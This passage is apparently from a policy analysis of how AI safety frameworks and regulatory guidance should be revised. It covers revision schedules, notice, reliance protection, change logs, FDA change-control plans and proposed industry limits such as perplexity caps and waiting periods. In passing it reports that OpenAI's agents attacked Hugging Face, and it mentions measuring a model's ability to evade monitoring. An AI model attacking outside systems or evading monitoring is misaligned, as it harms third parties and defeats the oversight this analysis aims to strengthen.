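Frequent revision corrects mistakes sooner, but it also makes firms expect their work to be wasted. The German experiment on carbon prices is good evidence that uncertainty about a rule discourages investment. It didn't vary how often the rule changed, so an official can't use it to judge whether six months between revisions is too short.

An authority can reduce the uncertainty by committing in advance to gather evidence and review the rule on a schedule. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen studied this approach, called planned adaptive regulation, in a 2010 survey of American health, safety and environmental rules. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires the EPA to review its main air-quality standards every five years.

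If the review date is fixed, firms know when to expect a change, and an amendment just before a product launch looks less suspicious if the review was already due. But firms can also wait for that date, and an authority can miss it, as the EPA often has. Experience with five-year reviews of air pollution is weak evidence about AI, where a model can be out of date within months.

Authorities can review their guidance without revising it. They can also publish clarifications between reviews, which can prompt firms to act, as the 2014 FAQ on leveraged lending did.

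### How much notice to give

Advance notice of a revision lets a firm stop spending on work that is about to become useless. It can also lead firms to ignore the old text as soon as they see the new one, and it lets a dangerous practice continue for longer. The evidence that firms use long notice well is poor, since many websites left their GDPR updates until the last month.

Firms need notice when an authority tightens its expectations, because they need time to make the required changes. They need much less notice when it loosens them, but critics need time to object before the change takes effect. The authority could therefore announce both kinds of change in advance and tell firms that the old text still applies in the meantime.

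Drafts can cause trouble if they stay drafts for years, as the FDA's 2019 draft on decision-support software did. ACUS suggests that an agency either make clear which drafts reflect its current thinking or set a date on which a draft will automatically take effect or lapse. With a lapse date, developers would have known not to design products around the draft indefinitely.

### Whether to protect firms that complied early

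When an authority changes a non-binding rule, a firm that complied with the old version can end up worse off than one that ignored it. ACUS advises agencies to give "due regard to any reasonable reliance interests", which means considering the money people spent and the plans they made by sensibly relying on the old version. It also advises agencies to state how far people may rely on each interpretation.

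American wage law goes further by giving employers a defence against overtime claims if they relied in good faith on a written opinion from the Labor Department's wage division. The defence holds even if the department later withdraws the opinion. The Supreme Court pointed to it in *Perez*, a case about mortgage-loan officers.

Protection lets firms keep old practices, which may not matter for a report format but does for weak security around a model's weights. It also favours established firms over newcomers, who have to meet the new text immediately. Firms that complied only on paper may also claim protection, so an authority should ask for dated records of real work.

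Parrillo's interviews suggest that firms worry about having to switch approaches, but they don't show how much sooner firms would comply if they were protected from this. A reasonable compromise is to let firms that comply early keep their systems and formats until they would have replaced them anyway, but to require all firms to make urgent safety changes.

### Comparing two revision schedules

The earlier comply-or-wait test can show how timing, notice and protection work together. Complying now is cheaper than waiting for the next revision when

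L > C(r + ps).

As before, C is the cost of complying, r is the share of that cost saved by delay, p is the chance of a change, s is the share of the work a change would waste, and L is the expected loss from waiting.

Suppose the following:

- Complying costs $10 million, and each year of delay saves 5% of that.
- Being out of line costs the firm an expected $2 million a year.
- In each half-year there is a 40% chance of a reason to change the requirement. A yearly revision covers two half-years, so the chance of a change is 64%.
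- A change without notice wastes half the work. With three months' notice it wastes 30%, because the firm can fit some changes into work it had already planned. Protection cuts the waste to 10%, with or without notice, because the firm has to make only the urgent changes.
- The authority never drops the requirement altogether, and the firm believes it will keep to its schedule.

| Schedule | Threshold for complying now | Expected loss from waiting | Cheaper choice |
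|---|---|---|---|
| Six-monthly, no notice | $2.25 million | $1 million | Wait |
| Yearly, no notice | $3.70 million | $2 million | Wait |
| Yearly, with notice | $2.42 million | $2 million | Wait |
| Yearly, with notice and protection | $1.14 million | $2 million | Comply now |
| Six-monthly, with protection but no notice | $0.65 million | $1 million | Comply now |

If the rules are revised every six months without notice, the firm waits. It faces the same calculation six months later, so it may never comply. The firm complies now if revisions are yearly and it is given notice and protection.

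Most of this result comes from protection, which in this example is enough even with six-monthly revisions. The slower schedule contributes little, because each yearly revision covers a whole year's reasons for change and so is more likely to change something. But the protection has to be generous, because if protected firms still had to redo a quarter of their work, the threshold with yearly revisions would be $2.1 million and the firm would wait.

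The yearly schedule also delays corrections. If someone finds a mistake at a random time, the average wait for a correction is three months with six-monthly revisions. With yearly revisions and three months' notice, the average wait is nine months, and protected firms may keep the old practice even longer.

Three to nine months is a long time in AI. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the tasks would be about 1.7 times as long after three months and nearly five times as long after nine.

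For frontier AI, revisions every six months with protection therefore look better than yearly ones. The authority would also need a way to make emergency changes that apply to everyone at once. It should define an emergency in advance, because firms that expect one at any moment will have to guess again.

### Whether to publish a change log with reasons

A change log shows firms that complied early which work they have to redo. It also helps outsiders tell whether a revision reflects learning or retreat, which is why SaferAI called for logs that give reasons. ACUS's advice to agencies includes numbering each document, marking old versions as revised or withdrawn, linking them to their successors and emailing people about changes.

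OpenAI promises in *Our principles* to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". Safety frameworks should meet the same standard. But OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a summary of changes that omitted a dropped commitment, which shows that companies' accounts of their revisions can be incomplete. There is no comparable evidence that a complete log would have stopped either company from dropping its commitment.

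A log takes little effort to write, but giving the real reason for a revision may reveal a security weakness. A company can give that reason to an outside reviewer and say publicly that it has done so. It can also ask someone who didn't draft the revision to compile the log, with the old and new wording side by side.

### Who may comment

Firms can often raise a problem with a regulator at any time, but the people a rule protects may have a real chance to do so only when the agency adopts or changes the rule. ACUS therefore asks agencies to consider what outsiders know that firms don't. It also warns that wide consultation takes staff time and can delay the guidance. Agencies can choose a simpler method, such as a webinar or a call for written comments that they don't promise to answer.

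An open invitation to comment doesn't guarantee a wide response. The leveraged lending proposal, for example, drew only 16 letters. Organised industries also have more money for lobbying, so an official may need to approach consumer groups or independent researchers directly.

An authority that urgently needs to tighten a rule can act first and take comments afterwards. ACUS recommends considering later comments whenever there was no earlier consultation. Loosening a rule is usually less urgent, so comments should come first. A company revising its own framework could do the same with its staff and outside evaluators. This approach rests mostly on common sense, since there is little evidence on how much comments improve guidance.

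### Who must approve a loosening

ACUS says an agency may tell junior officials to follow an interpretation while allowing more senior ones to change or waive it. This stops junior officials from quietly making exceptions but still gives firms someone to appeal to. In a company, the equivalent is to stop the team preparing a launch from weakening the rule that might delay it.

Requiring senior approval may not be enough to stop a firm from narrowing its own rules. Anthropic needed its board's approval to narrow its security standard, and it still narrowed the standard just before first applying it. This is weak evidence against board approval, because outsiders can't know what other changes the board discouraged, but it is a reason to add an outside check.

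Outside evaluators could provide a check. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) commits Anthropic to giving them ongoing access similar to an employee's, and their job includes verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments. Before the board votes on loosening a commitment, they could report whether the next model would meet the current wording.

If loosening promises becomes too hard, however, companies may avoid making strict ones. A company could reduce this risk by labeling some promises as experimental, with an end date, and requiring outside review only for changes to the others.

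### Agreeing changes in advance

The FDA lets makers of AI devices seek approval for future changes when they apply to sell a device. The maker describes the changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews as part of the application. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that the maker can then carry out the approved changes without a separate authorisation for each one.

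Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the three parts of a plan:

1. A description of the changes the maker intends to make.
2. The method it will use to develop, test and introduce them.
3. An assessment of their likely effects.

For example, the maker of a program that looks for tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from more hospitals. The plan would specify how to test each new version and how accurate it has to be. Training the program to find a different disease would be outside that plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the FDA's guidance explains when a change still needs a new application.

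The FDA issued a draft on 3 April 2023 and the final *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) on 4 December 2024. It published the current version (2025) in August 2025. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) found the 2024 text largely consistent with the draft, despite some notable changes. Makers that prepared early therefore probably wasted less work than developers who relied on the 2019 draft on decision-support software.

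Good figures are hard to find on how many manufacturers use these plans or how safe the changed devices have been. The argument for the plans rests mainly on their design.

An AI company could borrow part of that design. Its framework could name a harder test to use once the current one becomes too easy for models, or state what evidence would justify raising a capability threshold. The board and outside evaluators would approve these changes before anyone knew which model would benefit. Readers could then focus on the changes the company had not planned.

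The analogy has limits. A device maker changes its product under a fixed FDA standard, whereas an AI company would be changing the standard itself. The FDA can also keep a device off the market, a power that a company's own reviewers don't have over its models. The maker of a tumour detector knows what it is trying to measure, but an AI company may not know which dangerous ability will appear next.

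### Limits that depend on rivals

Some promises are too expensive for one company to keep if its rivals don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to a game in which everyone gains from cooperating, but each player is tempted not to. In the comply-or-wait test, the business a company would lose to less careful rivals adds to C.

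Felstead gives the example of a 2023 open letter that asked all AI developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Three years later, leading companies are themselves proposing shared limits.

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps. The first was to admit outside evaluators, which was the only step Anthropic could take by itself. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The third would extend cooperation to authoritarian governments. He said the steps were urgent because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

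The same month, OpenAI called for common measurements and incident reporting in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. In November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing limits partly on perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for instance by developing a successor to tools that read a model's written reasoning.

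OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) becomes "relative to people". According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This is a good revision rule in principle because it ties loosening to evidence. But Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

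Amodei published his second essay the same day. It proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a trial of the same idea.

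### Whether the proposed limits would work

Perplexity is a poor basis for a limit on its own. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed OpenAI's proposal and published his own company's scores, but listed three drawbacks. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes them:

- The measure misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.
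- Companies could change their training to make the score look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost.
- Companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models behaving in ways people didn't intend.

The second drawback would make paper compliance easy. Davidmanheim (2026) points out a simpler problem in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*. Models read text in small pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. This lowers their perplexity per token, so they would seem closer to a limit than they are. Measuring prediction per character of text should remove most of that difference.

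Kaplan wants to add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Adding these would make the test harder to game than perplexity alone. But Anthropic reworded its own threshold for AI research twice in 2026 after version 3.0, so a shared limit would need a definition that no single company could change.

The waiting period might not gain much time for safety work. Amodei hoped pacing could gain "an extra year or two," but Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Research would continue in the meantime with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

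In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It puts the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay at only two or three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock used the same group's model, so their estimate and the group's don't independently confirm each other. Lifland still supports waiting periods, partly because companies would get practice using them, but wants longer ones and an international agreement.

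Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its rivals do. He argues that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should slow down whatever others do. Anthropic's answer, quoted by Felstead, is that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. This is a fair argument against a long pause but a weaker reason to stop at 14 days, since Anthropic could extend the trial step by step and see how far it falls behind.

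In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Amodei's second essay partly answers this by proposing that a government agency have the power to block models. Amodei also wants states to be free to go further than federal law, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes.

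A shared limit may also be illegal. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a joint pause could count as such an agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that this risk may deter even useful cooperation such as joint safety testing. The legal risk depends on the design, and *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes four versions:

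| Version | How it works | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low |
| Collective agreement | Developers agree to pause under certain conditions | High |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests all the models, and developers agree to pause if any fails | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still real |
| Legal duty | The law requires tests, and a pause if they find dangerous abilities | Largely disappears |

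Features such as verification and penalties for cheating would make companies trust an agreement, but they would also prove it exists. Felstead doubts that a safety defence would succeed, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from engineers who had banned competitive bidding. He considers legislation the cleanest solution but saw no sign in June that it was imminent.

Until there is such a law, a company revising its framework could adopt a limit on its own for a fixed period, say six months, and let its embedded evaluators report publicly on whether it kept to it. It could then decide whether to renew the limit based on what its rivals had done. The company would know the most it could lose, and its rivals would have evidence that it had slowed down. Its lawyers should still check the wording, because a public offer to slow down if others do could look like an invitation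 to make an illegal agreement.
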